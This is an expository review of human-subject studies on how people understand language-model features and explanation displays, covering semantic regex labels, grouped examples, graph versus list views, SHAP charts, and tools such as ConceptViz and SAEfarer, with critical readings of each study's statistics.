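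Semantic regexes scored a little worse than English labels in tests by Boggust and colleagues, who describe the two as about equally accurate. Across six scores on three sets of features, EleutherAI's English labels had the higher average in 17 of 18 comparisons. Their lead was between 0.05 and 0.07 for detection and between 0.12 and 0.19 for purity, another score based on telling activating texts from random ones. The researchers also formally tested whether semantic regexes were at most a set margin worse than English. They could show this for clarity in all three sets, but for detection and responsiveness in only one set each.

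Clarity is the score most relevant to the experiment with people. An evaluator model writes texts from the label, and the score measures how much more strongly those texts activate the feature than random texts do. The two formats had nearly equal clarity scores throughout. The low scores for semantic regexes on the other measures may also be partly due to the evaluator, since GPT-4o mini judged them after reading only a short description of the language. But replacing it with the larger GPT-4o changed little. Detection on a sample of GPT-2 features was 0.82 for semantic regexes and 0.86 for the EleutherAI labels.

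The notation also lets a program count components. Boggust and colleagues examined 1,000 features per layer and found that semantic regexes get longer in later layers and rely more on fields and less on lexemes. Readers could therefore take a long pattern as a sign that the feature is complicated, at least if GPT-4o mini has described it properly.

### Writing phrases from a label

To test whether people understand the labels, the researchers recruited 24 AI experts from a single organisation, all of whom work with language models. They kept only GPT-2 features whose semantic regex and EleutherAI label both had a detection score above 75%, then picked 12 by hand and checked that both labels were accurate. Five features came from early layers, four from middle layers and three from late layers. Two respond to an exact string, one to the forms of a word, three to a category, two to something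 in a particular context, and four to more complex patterns.

Each participant saw six features, three with an English label and three with a semantic regex. Half of the participants started with the English labels. None of the participants saw example contexts. For each label, they wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss, described in the survey as a phrase that almost matches the label.

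The survey took about ten minutes. It explained every component of the language except the optional marker and gave one worked example, a feature for the length of prison sentences. "Spent four years behind bars" matches this feature, and "spent four years living in California" is a near miss. Participants wrote 425 of a possible 432 phrases meant to activate the features, and 143 of a possible 144 near misses.

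Boggust and colleagues ran all the phrases through GPT-2 and calculated a score for each participant and label:

score = max(a₁, a₂, a₃) − a_miss

Here a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the feature's activations on the three phrases, and a_miss is its activation on the near miss. A high score means the participant could write both a text that activates the feature and a similar one that doesn't. A score near or below zero means they couldn't tell the two apart. The researchers then averaged the scores for each format and compared the averages feature by feature, which makes sense because some features have much larger activations than others.

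The following example applies the measure to the cup feature. All the activations, shown in brackets, are invented.

| Reader's belief | Three phrases | Near miss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking measurements | one cup of milk (8), two tablespoons of butter (0), a pinch of salt (0) | half a cup of gravel (7) | 8 − 7 = 1 |
| An amount followed by "cup" | one cup of milk (8), half a cup of gravel (7), one cup of engine oil (6) | two tablespoons of butter (0) | 8 − 0 = 8 |
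| Cooking measurements | one cup of milk (8), two tablespoons of butter (0), a pinch of salt (0) | the train was late (0) | 8 − 0 = 8 |

The measure separates the first two readers, but the third still gets a full score for an easy near miss. Only the best of the three phrases counts, so the phrases about butter and salt don't lower this reader's score. Averaging the three activations would be stricter. So would having every participant predict which of a set of difficult texts, written by the researchers, activate the feature. But having participants write their own phrases shows what they have in mind, including misunderstandings that the researchers would not have thought to test.

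### Where each format failed

Participants did as well or better with semantic regexes on 9 of the 12 features. This is encouraging but not strong evidence, because if the formats were equally good, semantic regexes would still come out ahead on nine or more features about 7% of the time, ignoring ties. Each feature's result also depends on only about six people per format. Boggust and colleagues say they wanted insight into how experts read the labels rather than another measurement of reliability, and the individual phrases are more informative than the count.

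One feature activates on variants of "expected to". Its English label adds that the phrase is "frequently used to indicate anticipation or prediction regarding future events", which is true of the phrase but irrelevant to the feature. One participant took this detail as a condition for activation and offered "He does not know meaning of the phrase expected to" as a near miss, since nobody in the sentence anticipates anything, but the sentence activated the feature strongly. The semantic regex, `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]`, omits this detail, and everyone who saw it wrote strongly activating phrases and a near miss that did not activate the feature. In slides for a 2026 conference talk, Boggust and colleagues show one successful near miss, "She's expecting in November", which keeps the verb and drops "to".

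Another English label was accurate but easy to misread. It described a "reference to time, specifically indicating hours in the 'p.m.' format", and one participant thought any evening time would do and left out "p.m.", which the feature needs. The mistake is understandable, because people normally read "p.m." as a reference to the time of day. The notation `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` makes it clear that the text must contain the exact characters "p.m.", and with it every participant included them.

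English labels did substantially better on two features. One activates on days of the week in full sentences. Many people who saw `[:field days of the week:]` wrote just "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. The English label, "days of the week indicating specific events", led people to write longer phrases that activated the feature more strongly.

This failure differs from the other two because the person who wrote "Monday" may have known which words matter, and a single word does fit the pattern. With invented activations of 1 for "Monday", 6 for a full sentence and 0 for a near miss, the two participants would score 1 and 6, although both could tell what fits the pattern from what doesn't. The low score is still partly fair, because the feature responds more strongly to days in sentences and the semantic regex didn't indicate this. The same kind of extra wording that misled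 a reader about "expected to" was helpful here.

### Limits of the comparison

Boggust and colleagues chose only features with two accurate labels so that participants were not just reacting to wrong information. This was sensible for comparing formats, but the result doesn't carry over to a typical dashboard, where many labels are wrong. Semantic regexes had lower average detection and purity scores than the EleutherAI labels, so they could well do worse on features chosen at random. A wrong label in an exact notation might also mislead readers more than a vague one, because they would be less likely to doubt it.

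Besides differing in notation, the English labels came from a different prompt, were based on twenty contexts instead of ten, and were much longer. A plain translation such as "any form of 'expect' followed by 'to'" has the same content as the semantic regex, with no symbols to learn. Boggust and colleagues didn't test such labels, so participants may have benefited from the notation or from the absence of extra detail. If the absence of detail is what helped, better instructions to the labelling model would help as much as a new language.

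Huang and colleagues, who introduced the stricter test of OpenAI's labels, had warned that people would need specialised training to use structured languages. The participants managed with a page of instructions, and they asked more questions about the English labels than about the semantic regexes. But they work with language models, many probably know ordinary regular expressions, and the survey repeated the definitions next to each semantic regex. The study doesn't show how a newcomer would manage, or how much the wording of a label matters when example contexts are on the same page. A reader who sees "p.m." highlighted in ten snippets probably wouldn't leave it out, whatever the label.

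### Explaining surprising words

*Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2024) provides evidence on grouping. The study used simple classifiers trained to tell one-star Amazon reviews from five-star ones. The classifiers give every word a weight and add up the weights of the words in a review. "Feature" here has its older meaning of an input to a model, so each feature is a word.

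Some of the weights look like mistakes. The word "problems" counts as evidence of a positive review, because satisfied customers write "no more problems" and "without any problems". For car products, "fit" counts as evidence of a negative review, because customers rarely mention the fit unless it is bad. Someone who sees only the word and its weight cannot know this, and may distrust the classifier or invent a wrong explanation.

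Qu and colleagues recruited 300 English speakers with online shopping experience through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each person worked on four surprising words, two positive and two negative. To find surprising words automatically, the researchers used BART, an older language model, to estimate how positive each word sounds. BART's estimates closely matched participants' first impressions, with a correlation of 0.91 over 600 words.

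For each of the four words, participants first chose whether it was evidence of a positive or negative review. They then listed situations in which a reviewer might use it that way, and said whether an AI system should treat the word as strong evidence. The right answer to the last question was always yes, but they didn't know that. There were six versions of the interface, with 50 people in each:

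| Interface | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Only the word and the questions |
| Examples | 25 positive and 25 negative reviews containing the word, chosen at random |
| Patterns | Up to five common phrases per sentiment, each with three reviews |
| Distribution | A pie chart of how many reviews with the word were positive and negative |
| Examples and distribution | The reviews and the pie chart, with the number of reviews of each kind |
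| Patterns and distribution | The phrases and the pie chart, with the number of reviews for each phrase |

The patterns are the grouped examples. To find positive patterns for "minutes", the program goes through the positive reviews that contain the word and adds neighbouring words, up to five on each side. It keeps the shortest phrase that BART classifies as positive with a probability above 0.8. It then selects the most frequent phrase and adds other frequent phrases that differ in meaning from those already selected. The results for "minutes" include "5 minutes to install" on the positive side and "broke within minutes" on the negative side.

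N2G builds context in a similar way, but it checks each step against the neuron it describes, whereas this program relies on a different model's output. The classifier takes only single words as input and can't distinguish "no more problems" from "problems with". The patterns therefore explain why the word is more common in positive reviews, not anything the classifier does with the phrase.

### Grouped and ungrouped examples

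Without any help, participants chose the right sentiment 50% of the time. In 25% of all answers, they both chose the right sentiment and judged the word to be strong evidence. Guessing on two yes-or-no questions would give the same rates. The words were therefore surprising, and any improvement had to come from the interface. The table shows which interfaces did significantly better than showing nothing.

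| Interface | Right sentiment | Right sentiment and strong evidence | Valid situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | No | Yes | Yes |
| Patterns | Yes | No (p = 0.056) | Yes |
| Distribution | Yes | Yes | No |
| Examples and distribution | Yes | Yes | No |
| Patterns and distribution | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only patterns with a distribution improved all three results, probably because the two parts give different information. The pie chart shows which sentiment is more common. The examples can't show this because there are always 25 of each, so a reader of 50 reviews about "minutes" sees quick installations and early breakdowns in equal numbers. The patterns add the reason, in a few short phrases that people can compare at a glance, while people with ungrouped reviews have to find the common phrases themselves.

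The times fit this explanation, since only participants with examples alone took significantly longer over all the questions than those with no help. Adding a chart to the ungrouped reviews may even have discouraged reading, because participants had to switch between the two and had less reason to go back through 50 reviews once they had found the answer in the chart. Qu and colleagues found three answers that cited only the chart, such as a remark that "zipper" appears more often in negative reviews.

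The differences between interfaces could also be due to chance. Qu and colleagues compared every interface with showing nothing and never compared the interfaces with one another, so a "yes" in one row of the table and a "no" in another doesn't mean that the first interface was significantly better than the second. For example, the table shows that examples helped people list valid situations, but it shows no such benefit when a pie chart was added. The pie chart may have removed the benefit, but chance could easily produce the same pattern if one result fell just above the cutoff and the other just below it. The advantage of grouped over ungrouped examples is therefore plausible but not established.

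The measure of valid situations is imperfect too. An answer counted as valid if it was about product reviews, included the word and fitted the sentiment the participant had chosen, even if that choice was wrong. Someone who thought "problems" was negative could write "I had problems with the zipper" and have the answer counted as valid. Judging the answers also took some interpretation. Three authors reached only moderate agreement on a trial set (a kappa of 0.58, where 1 is perfect), and one of them then coded the remaining answers alone.

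Participants' opinions of the interfaces again differed from their performance. People who saw only the pie chart made more correct judgements than people who saw nothing, but they didn't rate the system as significantly more understandable, helpful or trustworthy. People who saw examples and a chart rated it higher on all three, although they were not significantly better at listing valid situations. None of the interfaces changed how confident people were in their answers. Qu and colleagues warn that numbers alone can lead people to accept that a model is right without understanding why. The density and histogram on a feature dashboard carry a similar risk if readers take them as evidence for the label.

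### From grouped reviews to merged views

A pattern with its number of reviews resembles a branch of a tree with its number of contexts. Both replace many texts with a short shared phrase and show how common it is. The study gives some reason to expect that a merged view would help readers more than a long list, and that it should include counts. It also supports keeping some full contexts available, since each pattern came with three complete reviews. Full contexts would be most useful alongside a graph that joins the beginning of one context to the end of another, because readers could check whether a phrase had really occurred.

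But the patterns differed from the ungrouped examples in more than their grouping. The program selected varied phrases that clearly sounded positive or negative, which left out reviews where the word's role was unclear. Participants also had at most 30 reviews to read instead of 50. An ungrouped list of 30 well-chosen reviews might have worked just as well. To test merging itself, researchers would have to give everyone the same contexts, as a list for some people and as a tree or graph for others.

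The patterns were also plain lists of phrases, so the study did not test whether people can follow branches or would combine "in" with "left" in a graph of the hand phrases. Participants also had an easier problem than someone studying a language-model feature, because they already knew which word mattered and had to work out only why. Someone reading a dashboard often has to find the important words first.

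The biggest difference may be that participants saw both positive and negative phrases. They could compare "5 minutes to install" with "broke within minutes" and see what changed. A merged view of a feature normally contains only activating contexts, so it would show the equivalent of the positive phrases, and readers would have to imagine the negative ones.

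## Experiments comparing text with visual displays

No published study appears to have shown people the same language-model feature as a list of contexts and as a merged view, then tested what they understood. The syntax-based views that rkique published do not appear to have been tested this way either. But researchers have compared text and visual formats for other material, such as collections of model answers, chains of reasoning and explanations of single predictions. This evidence is indirect, and the results often depend on whether a study measured accuracy, speed, confidence or preference.

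Two displays can also contain different information, as the list and the graph of the hand phrases do. If people did better with one, the cause could be its format or its information.

### The same texts as a list and as a graph

The closest experiments to the missing one tested GROVE, the tool that merges many answers from a language model into one graph. Reif and colleagues ran three online experiments in which people imagined they were designing a fantasy game and looked at generated descriptions of monsters and places. Each person used the graph for one topic and a plain scrolling list for the other.

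In the diversity experiment, people saw two sets of answers to the same prompt and judged which was more varied. The sets differed slightly in temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are, and choosing the higher-temperature set counted as correct. In the single-set experiment, people saw 20 answers and identified, for example, which name appeared most often or which of several texts was one of the answers. In the comparison experiment, they saw 20 answers to each of two hidden prompts and answered questions such as which prompt had probably produced a given sentence.

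| Experiment | People analysed | Accuracy, graph compared with list | Time, graph compared with list | Preferred display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity | 36 | 12 points higher | 10.9 seconds less per question (p = 0.052) | Graph, strongly |
| Single set | 26 | 5.7 points lower | 1.0 minute more (p = 0.15) | Strong preferences in both directions |
| Comparison | 40 | 10 points lower | 58 seconds more (p = 0.12) | Mixed |

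All three differences in accuracy were statistically significant, but none of the differences in time were.

Studying a feature is much like the task in the single-set experiment, because the reader has to find what the texts share and judge whether another text belongs with them. The result therefore suggests that a merged view could make comprehension slightly worse, but the evidence is weak because Reif and colleagues had to leave out 18 of the 44 participants, who hadn't completed both conditions. A graph might still help with a quick judgement like the one in the diversity experiment, such as whether a feature has one trigger or several.

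It isn't clear why the list did better on detailed questions. Part of the reason may be that GROVE merges similar words, which can hide the exact wording of an answer. But people could in principle trace each answer's line through the graph, so they may have found the lines hard to follow. Some participants called the graph "visually dense", while others complained that with the list they had to "scroll a lot and remember what you read 20 lines ago".

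Feature contexts might suit a graph better than the descriptions in these experiments did, because a graph can line up the contexts on the activating token, and N2G can trim them first. But a dashboard's list highlights the activating tokens, which should make it easier to use than the plain list in these experiments.

In all three experiments, participants favoured the graph when asked which display better helped them understand the range of answers, even though they were more accurate with the list in two of the experiments. When they rated each display separately, the ratings did not differ significantly. About 80% liked the idea of combining the two, but none of the experiments tested a combination.

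### The same reasoning as text and as a diagram

In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) kept the information much more constant between the text and the diagram. They had GPT-5.4 explain the answer to a puzzle as an argument map, a set of statements linked by whether they support or oppose one another. They turned each map into both a text with headings and bullet points and an interactive diagram. The diagram shortened each statement to a few words, but people could point at it to see the full statement.

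The 204 participants each saw one format and worked on one kind of puzzle. In the word puzzles, for example, participants used a schedule to work out when someone could have gone to the park. In the picture puzzles, they chose the image that completes a pattern. For each of 15 puzzles, participants gave an answer, read the model's reasoning and then gave a final answer. In five, the reasoning supported a wrong answer.

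| Outcome, diagram compared with text | Word puzzles | Picture puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong reasoning | 14.4 points less often | No significant difference |
| Replaced a wrong answer with the right one | 12.7 points more often | 23.3 points less often |
| Rejected correct reasoning | No significant difference | 18.6 points more often |
| Satisfaction | 0.76 lower | 0.74 higher |
| Mental effort | 0.53 higher | 0.94 higher |

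In the word puzzles, the benefit came from the hard questions, where people with diagrams followed wrong reasoning 19.9 percentage points less often. Each person saw four hard questions with wrong reasoning, so those with diagrams made about 0.8 fewer mistakes on average. Their overall rate of good decisions on hard questions, which also counts accepting correct reasoning, was 5.7 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.064). The diagrams may also have made people doubt some correct reasoning.

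Wang and colleagues think a diagram helps when its structure matches the structure of the problem. Each box in a word puzzle's diagram is a step that people can check. In the picture puzzles, people had to go back and forth between an image and boxes of words describing it, and many asked for marks on the image itself. If this explanation is right, a tree should suit the cup feature, which activates on an amount followed by a word. It would suit a feature for sarcasm less well, because sarcastic sentences have no fixed order or vocabulary.

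For both kinds of puzzle, participants were more satisfied with the format that led to worse decisions. Wang and colleagues also cite Delarue and colleagues' study of recommender systems, which suggest things like films or products. Its participants found graphs more usable and intuitive than lists of the factors behind a recommendation, but they sometimes understood text explanations better.

Before the main experiment, Wang and colleagues asked ten people to try an early version and sketch improvements. Many found the full sentences in the boxes too long to scan, and one suggested a limit of three or four layers with three to five boxes each. The tree of hand phrases fits this limit, with four layers of at most four entries each.

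### Written explanations beside charts

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) describes ELIA, a website that adds machine-written explanations to charts of what happens inside OLMo-2, an open language model. Its three main pages show a heatmap of how much each word in the prompt influenced each word in the answer, a three-dimensional plot that places the prompt among tasks such as translation or naming a capital, and a diagram of the features active in each layer and how they influence one another. A model that can read images writes the explanation for each chart from the picture and a summary of the data.

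Eighteen computer science undergraduates spent about an hour with ELIA. They rated each page and answered three multiple-choice questions about it. Those with the least experience of language models got 95% right on average, those with some experience 98%, and the most experienced 100%. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30, which was not significant (p = 0.23). Eidt and Feldhus take this as a sign that ELIA made comprehension easier for people with less experience.

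The result doesn't support that conclusion. With 18 people, a correlation must be at least about 0.47 to be significant. If the true correlation were 0.30, a study of this size would miss it more than three times out of four. A study would need about 85 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A rough 95% confidence interval for ELIA's result runs from −0.19 to 0.67, so the data are compatible with either no relationship or a strong one.

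The questions also left little room for experience to affect the scores. Students averaged 95% on nine questions, less than half a mistake each, so people with very different levels of understanding could all have got nearly full marks. More importantly, nobody used ELIA without the written explanations, so the beginners might have scored just as well with the charts alone. They might also have scored well because the questions were easy. Students often relied on the person running the session for context, help that a visitor to the website wouldn't have.

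Eidt and Feldhus also report a clear preference for interactive displays over static ones. Students rated the task plot and feature diagram pages higher than the heatmap page (p = 0.006), and found the heatmap confusing. But the three pages show different kinds of analysis, and the heatmap is interactive too. The main feature diagram also overwhelmed some students, despite its interactive controls. To find out whether interaction helps, researchers would need to compare interactive and static versions of the same chart.

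The written explanations can add errors. ELIA checks their statements against the data, using simple rules and the same model that wrote them. It confirmed 628 of 667 statements (94%). But one confirmed statement was that the word "The" mattered because it "set the formal tone and introduced the subject matter". ELIA had checked only that the word's influence score was above a threshold, which isn't evidence about tone.

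*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that when people received machine-written text with seven kinds of explanation chart, their ratings of their own understanding rose by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and their trust rose by 0.26 points. The analysis suggests that trust rose because people felt they understood more. However, a fluent but unfounded remark about formal tone could raise both ratings.

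People seem to like having text and a chart together. *Accessible Text Descriptions for UpSet Plots* (2025) compared a chart of how several groups overlap, a text description of the same data, and both together. People took about 40 seconds longer with text alone, on tasks that averaged around two minutes. Of the 83 participants, 57 preferred having both. One said that checking the chart against the text took a little longer but made them more confident in the accuracy.

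### Charts with extra information

A more complex chart may be worth using if it shows something a simpler one leaves out. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, with a model that predicts house prices from 12 variables, such as the crime rate and the number of rooms. These input variables are the "features" in the title, and SHAP is a method that splits a prediction into a contribution from each one.

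Suppose a model's average predicted house price is $200,000, and it predicts $225,000 for one house. The number of rooms adds $30,000, the crime rate adds $10,000 and a remote location subtracts $15,000. A bar chart shows each contribution as a separate bar. A waterfall plot starts at $200,000 and begins each bar where the previous one ended, so the last one ends at $225,000. A force plot puts the positive contributions on one side of the prediction and the negative ones on the other, as if pushing against each other.

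Each participant in the first experiment used two of the three charts, and 267 participants passed the attention checks. For each chart, they answered nine questions about which variables mattered most, whether variables had a positive or negative effect, and how contributions add up. The table shows the chance that a typical participant would answer correctly, calculated from the study's statistical model.

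| Chart | Which variables matter most | Positive or negative effect | How contributions add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar chart | 87% | 44% | 49% |
| Waterfall plot | 88% | 47% | 56% |
| Force plot | 77% | 44% | 40% |

Waterfall plots did not do significantly better than bar charts overall, even on questions about adding contributions. They seemed to have a small advantage on some questions when people saw them second. The waterfall plot's running total may not have helped much because people could add the numbers on a bar chart themselves.

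The force plot's lower score on the first type of question is more likely due to its format, since it contains much the same information as the waterfall plot and the answer was available in all three charts. The disadvantage mostly disappeared when people had already used one of the other charts, so some of it may reflect unfamiliarity. A second experiment, with 279 people, changed details such as the force plot's placement of positive contributions on the left. These changes made no clear difference.

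Response times differed only slightly, although people took longer to answer the basic questions with a force plot. They also rated the force plot as less informative. People who found a chart more informative tended to answer more questions correctly, so preference and accuracy don't always conflict, though they did for the argument diagrams.

### Conclusions that the display doesn't support

One of the questions participants most often got wrong was what would happen to the predicted price if a variable increased. SHAP values alone can't show this, but 91% of participants said the price would go up or down. In the example above, the crime rate may add $10,000 because it is unusually low, so someone who takes the bar to mean that more crime raises the price would get the effect backwards. Answering that more crime would lower the price is probably right about houses, but that answer comes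 from common sense rather than the chart. Collaris and colleagues suspect that many participants answered this way.

Readers of a feature page can make a similar mistake by assuming that a feature promotes the subject that activates it. A neat tree of contexts in which "cup" follows an amount could also make them certain that "cup" activates the feature only after an amount.

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues studied such mistakes directly in 200 people. They used two simple models, so that the explanations would be accurate, and explained each model in four ways. The explanations showed the model's structure, a map of which inputs lead to which prediction, the relative importance of each input variable, or a counterfactual. A counterfactual gives the smallest change that would alter the result, such as "The bank would have approved the loan if your income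 had been $5,000 higher". Readers may mistakenly take this to mean that income is the most important variable.

For each explanation, participants judged one statement about something it showed and one about something it didn't, and said how confident they were. They understood the map and the variable importances best, but also drew unsupported conclusions from these most often. Participants who correctly judged a statement about something the explanation showed were more confident than those who got it wrong. But when the information was missing, participants who wrongly thought they could judge the statement from the explanation were more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't.

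People were most confident where their confidence was least justified, so asking them how sure they are is a poor way to find misunderstandings. In a study of merged views, a reader who wrongly combined "in" with "left" might be more confident than a careful reader who hesitated.

But the study doesn't show that making an explanation easier to read causes people to draw more unsupported conclusions. The four explanations contained different information, and each had its own statement about what was missing. Some of those statements may have been more tempting than others, and with only four kinds of explanation, one or two could produce the overall pattern. A better test would present the same information in an easy and a difficult format, and ask the same questions about what was missing.

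Xuan and colleagues suggest stating an explanation's limitations or adding another explanation that covers what the first leaves out. On a feature page, showing a few near-miss examples would probably work better than a general warning, because readers would have to remember the warning.

### Differences between readers

The same format may not suit everyone. Wang and colleagues measured need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. In the word puzzles, people in the upper half followed wrong reasoning 19.5 points less often with a diagram than with text, while people in the lower half showed no reliable difference. But across both kinds of puzzle, people with a higher need for cognition also rejected more correct reasoning when they had diagrams, so the diagrams may have made them more sceptical in general rather than better at telling good reasoning from bad.

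In two experiments with 546 participants, Collaris and colleagues found little evidence for their hypothesis that experienced people benefit more from complex charts. Familiarity with charts and knowledge of AI made no substantial difference to which chart worked best, and cognitive skills had only small and inconsistent effects. People who said they knew more about AI found the charts more informative but answered slightly fewer questions correctly. All these traits were self-reported. The first experiment required at least a bachelor's degree, so the results may not apply to people with less education.

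In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, people who had seen fewer AI explanations before reported gaining more from the added text. Beginners may need the text more, or they may be less likely to notice when it claims more than the chart shows. A test with correct and incorrect explanations could distinguish these possibilities, as the wrong reasoning did in the puzzle study.

A website could let readers choose their own format, but it is unclear whether they would choose the one that helps them most. In the single-set experiment with GROVE, many people strongly favoured either the list or the graph. The correlation between preferring a display and being more accurate with it was 0.23 (p = 0.27). With 26 people, this is as inconclusive as the correlation in the ELIA study.

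## Studies of people working with feature-exploration tools

In the experiments described so far, researchers picked the feature, the display and the question. People who use a full feature-exploration tool have to find a feature worth studying among many thousands and decide when they know enough about it. A few small studies have recorded how they do this. Most collected opinions and comments instead of scores, so they are better evidence of how people work than of how much they understand.

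### From a concept to a feature

*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for people who want to know whether a model has a feature for a concept they have in mind, such as plants. The version described covers 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 features each, or about 426,000 in total. Li, Wen and colleagues show how the tool works by following an expert user who looks for a plant feature.

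When the user types "plant", the tool calculates how similar the query is in meaning to each feature's label. GPT-4o then suggests a more specific query, "words related to plant and its associations with cultivation, agriculture". A chart shows that more labels are close in meaning to the new query than to "plant", and the user accepts the suggestion.

The user then has to choose a layer. To suggest one, the tool takes the 10, 100 and 1,000 features whose labels best match the query. For each set, it ranks the layers by how many of those features they contain, then it averages each layer's three ranks. If layer A ranks first, second and third, and layer B ranks sixth, first and first, their averages are 2 and about 2.7. The tool therefore places A higher, although B contains more of the top 100 and top 1,000 features.

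Layer 4 ranks highly for plants, and the user selects it. But the search and the ranking both depend on labels that GPT-4o mini wrote from the contexts that activate each feature most strongly. A layer can rank highly because its labels happen to mention plants more often, and the search may miss a plant feature with a bad label.

The next view is a UMAP map of the layer's labels, with the usual distortions of such maps. A red pin marks the query, and the matching features are blue. As the user zooms in, the tool divides the map into 10, 30 or 90 groups and names each after its most characteristic words. The user goes from a scientific region to food and then to an environmental group, where they find feature 983, labeled "references to plants and plant-related topics". The feature's page shows that it mostly involves forms of one word, such as "plant", "plants" and "planted".

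The last two views are for testing. In one, the user enters new texts containing "plant" and sees how strongly each token activates the feature. In the other, the user steers the model, which means changing its activity while it writes:

new activity = old activity + strength × direction of the feature

A positive strength increases the feature's influence, and a negative strength reduces it. The user gives the model the opening "I walked into the most beautiful garden in the world and wanted". The continuations are full of plants when the strength is positive and focus on the surroundings and the visitor's emotions when it is negative.

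Li and colleagues conclude that the feature responds to the word "plant" and also to its botanical meaning. The tests they describe don't fully separate the two. The new texts all contained the word, so they can't show whether "The roses need watering" would activate the feature. The garden opening also made plants a likely subject before any steering. An opening that could lead to either meaning of "plant", such as "Next to the river stood a large", would have better tested which one the feature promotes.

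### Where the label and the activations disagree

ConceptViz includes a chart called the activation-similarity matrix, which helps users find texts that don't fit a feature's label. Each point is one sampled text. The horizontal axis ranks the texts by similarity to the label, with the most similar on the right. The vertical axis ranks them by their highest activation, with the strongest at the top. If the label is good, the texts most similar to it should also activate the feature most, so the points should lie near the diagonal from bottom left to top right.

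The cup feature from earlier, with its misleading label "cooking measurements", would produce points like these:

| Text | Activation | Similarity to the label | Position | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stir in one cup of rice | High | High | Top right | The label fits |
| Tip half a cup of gravel into the fish tank | High | Low | Top left | The label misses a trigger |
| Add two tablespoons of butter | None | High | Bottom right | The label is too broad |
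| The train was late | None | Low | Bottom left | The label fits |

For the plant feature, one point was near the top but far to the left. The user opened that text and found that "plant" meant a factory. The label describes only vegetation, so a reader who trusted it would have predicted no activation. A list of texts from the same sample might also have shown the factory text, but a reader would have had to notice it among many texts about gardens and crops.

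A point can fall off the diagonal even when the label is right. The activation comes from a single token but the similarity comes from the whole text, so a long news report that mentions a potted plant once could activate the feature strongly and still have little in common with the label. Ranks can also exaggerate small differences, since one of twenty texts has to come last even if they all fit the label almost equally well.

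The bottom right corner is potentially the most useful because near misses would appear there, but only if the sample includes them. The texts come from Neuronpedia, which provides samples at different activation strengths. If every text in a sample activates the feature at least slightly, the butter example will never appear on the chart.

### Twelve students' ratings

Li and colleagues tested ConceptViz with 12 computer science students from a local university. All had taken part in research on language models and knew something about SAEs, and three had experience with explainability research. After 20 minutes of training, they had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions". They then spent 20 minutes exploring a subject of their choice, such as food or history, aiming to find and check at least one meaningful feature. Finally, they completed a questionnaire and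 an interview.

Average ratings on a five-point scale ranged from 4.33 (ease of learning) to 4.67 (workflow and willingness to use the tool again). The six views each averaged between 4.42 and 4.58. Nobody gave a rating below neutral, and only 4 of the 120 answers were neutral. The gap between the highest and lowest averages is equivalent to four people each giving one point more, so the ratings do little to show which parts of the tool work best.

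In the comments, one student valued seeing the texts whose activations didn't match the label. Another found that the promoted words and the most activating tokens together quickly made a feature's meaning clear. The student who complained about the map said that relevant and irrelevant features sometimes weren't far enough apart, and that steering sometimes took several attempts to produce anything informative.

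The study didn't compare the tool with another, so it can't show whether the students would have done better or worse with Neuronpedia. It also didn't score comprehension. Li and colleagues don't report which features the students chose for "negative emotions" or whether those features activated on new texts about fear or grief. The task may not have had a single right answer, since a layer could have separate features for anger and sadness. The ratings therefore show that the students were satisfied, and in the comments the students said which parts of the tool they used.

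Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) note in *From Attribution to Action* that Li and colleagues' study didn't examine how steering affected people's trust or their ideas about how the model works. Li and colleagues acknowledge that newcomers to SAEs could face difficulties that the students in their study did not.

### Finding features through a classifier's mistakes

SAEfarer is for people who start with a model's errors instead of a concept. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* demonstrates it on a version of BERT that sorts news articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. The SAE has 6,144 features and keeps the eight strongest at each token. For each feature, the tool takes all the articles that activate it and counts how many have each combination of predicted and true topic. The user picks a combination, and the tool ranks the features by

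share = activating articles with that combination / all activating articles

If a feature activates in 200 articles, and 30 of them are Sci/Tech articles that the classifier labeled Business, the feature's share for that mistake is 15%. Users can also choose "any" or "different" for either topic. Choosing "any" for the predicted topic and "different" for the true one ranks the features by their overall error rate.

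A high share of misclassified articles doesn't mean that the feature caused the mistakes. A feature that responds to the names of electronics companies could rank highly because articles about those companies are hard to classify, even if it had no influence on the classifier. Shares based on few articles are also unreliable, since a feature active in only two articles has an error rate of 50% if one is misclassified. The table shows how often each feature activates, which helps readers spot these cases. The table treats weak activations the same as strong ones, although weak ones are often less specific.

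Five PhD students who research interpretability or explainability tested SAEfarer in two-hour video calls. They practised on one model, and the researchers checked that they could read the charts. They then had 30 minutes to explore the news classifier freely before an interview. On a standard usability questionnaire, they gave SAEfarer scores from 70 to 90 out of 100. The average was 79, which corresponds to "Good".

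The students found the rankings helpful, but some didn't find it obvious how to rank by error rate. Some also doubted the quality of the SAE, and one said the tool was nice but would be "limited by the quality of the SAEs". Students often asked to see the whole article behind each example.

### Why short snippets misled people

SAEfarer shows only the token with the highest activation and a few tokens around it, which was sometimes too little for the students to understand the feature. The short context was also a problem for features with high error rates, because the students often thought the classifier's mistake looked reasonable. For example, an article labeled Sci/Tech in the dataset might really be about business. The students would have needed the rest of the article to tell whether the classifier or the dataset was wrong.

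Another problem was that a student who copied a snippet into the tool's test box could get different activations from those shown in the example. This is expected, because the model activity that the SAE takes as input at each token includes information from other tokens in the article, and the snippet leaves most of them out.

BERT reads text in both directions, so a snippet can leave out important tokens on either side. One feature in the news classifier activates on the first number in a sports score. A snippet that stops before the second number could omit what makes the first number part of a score. In GPT-style models, later tokens don't affect a feature's activation on an earlier token, but a snippet can still leave out important earlier ones. If a snippet for the cup feature began at "cup of gravel", the amount would be missing and the feature would stay inactive. A reader might then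 conclude that gravel prevents activation.

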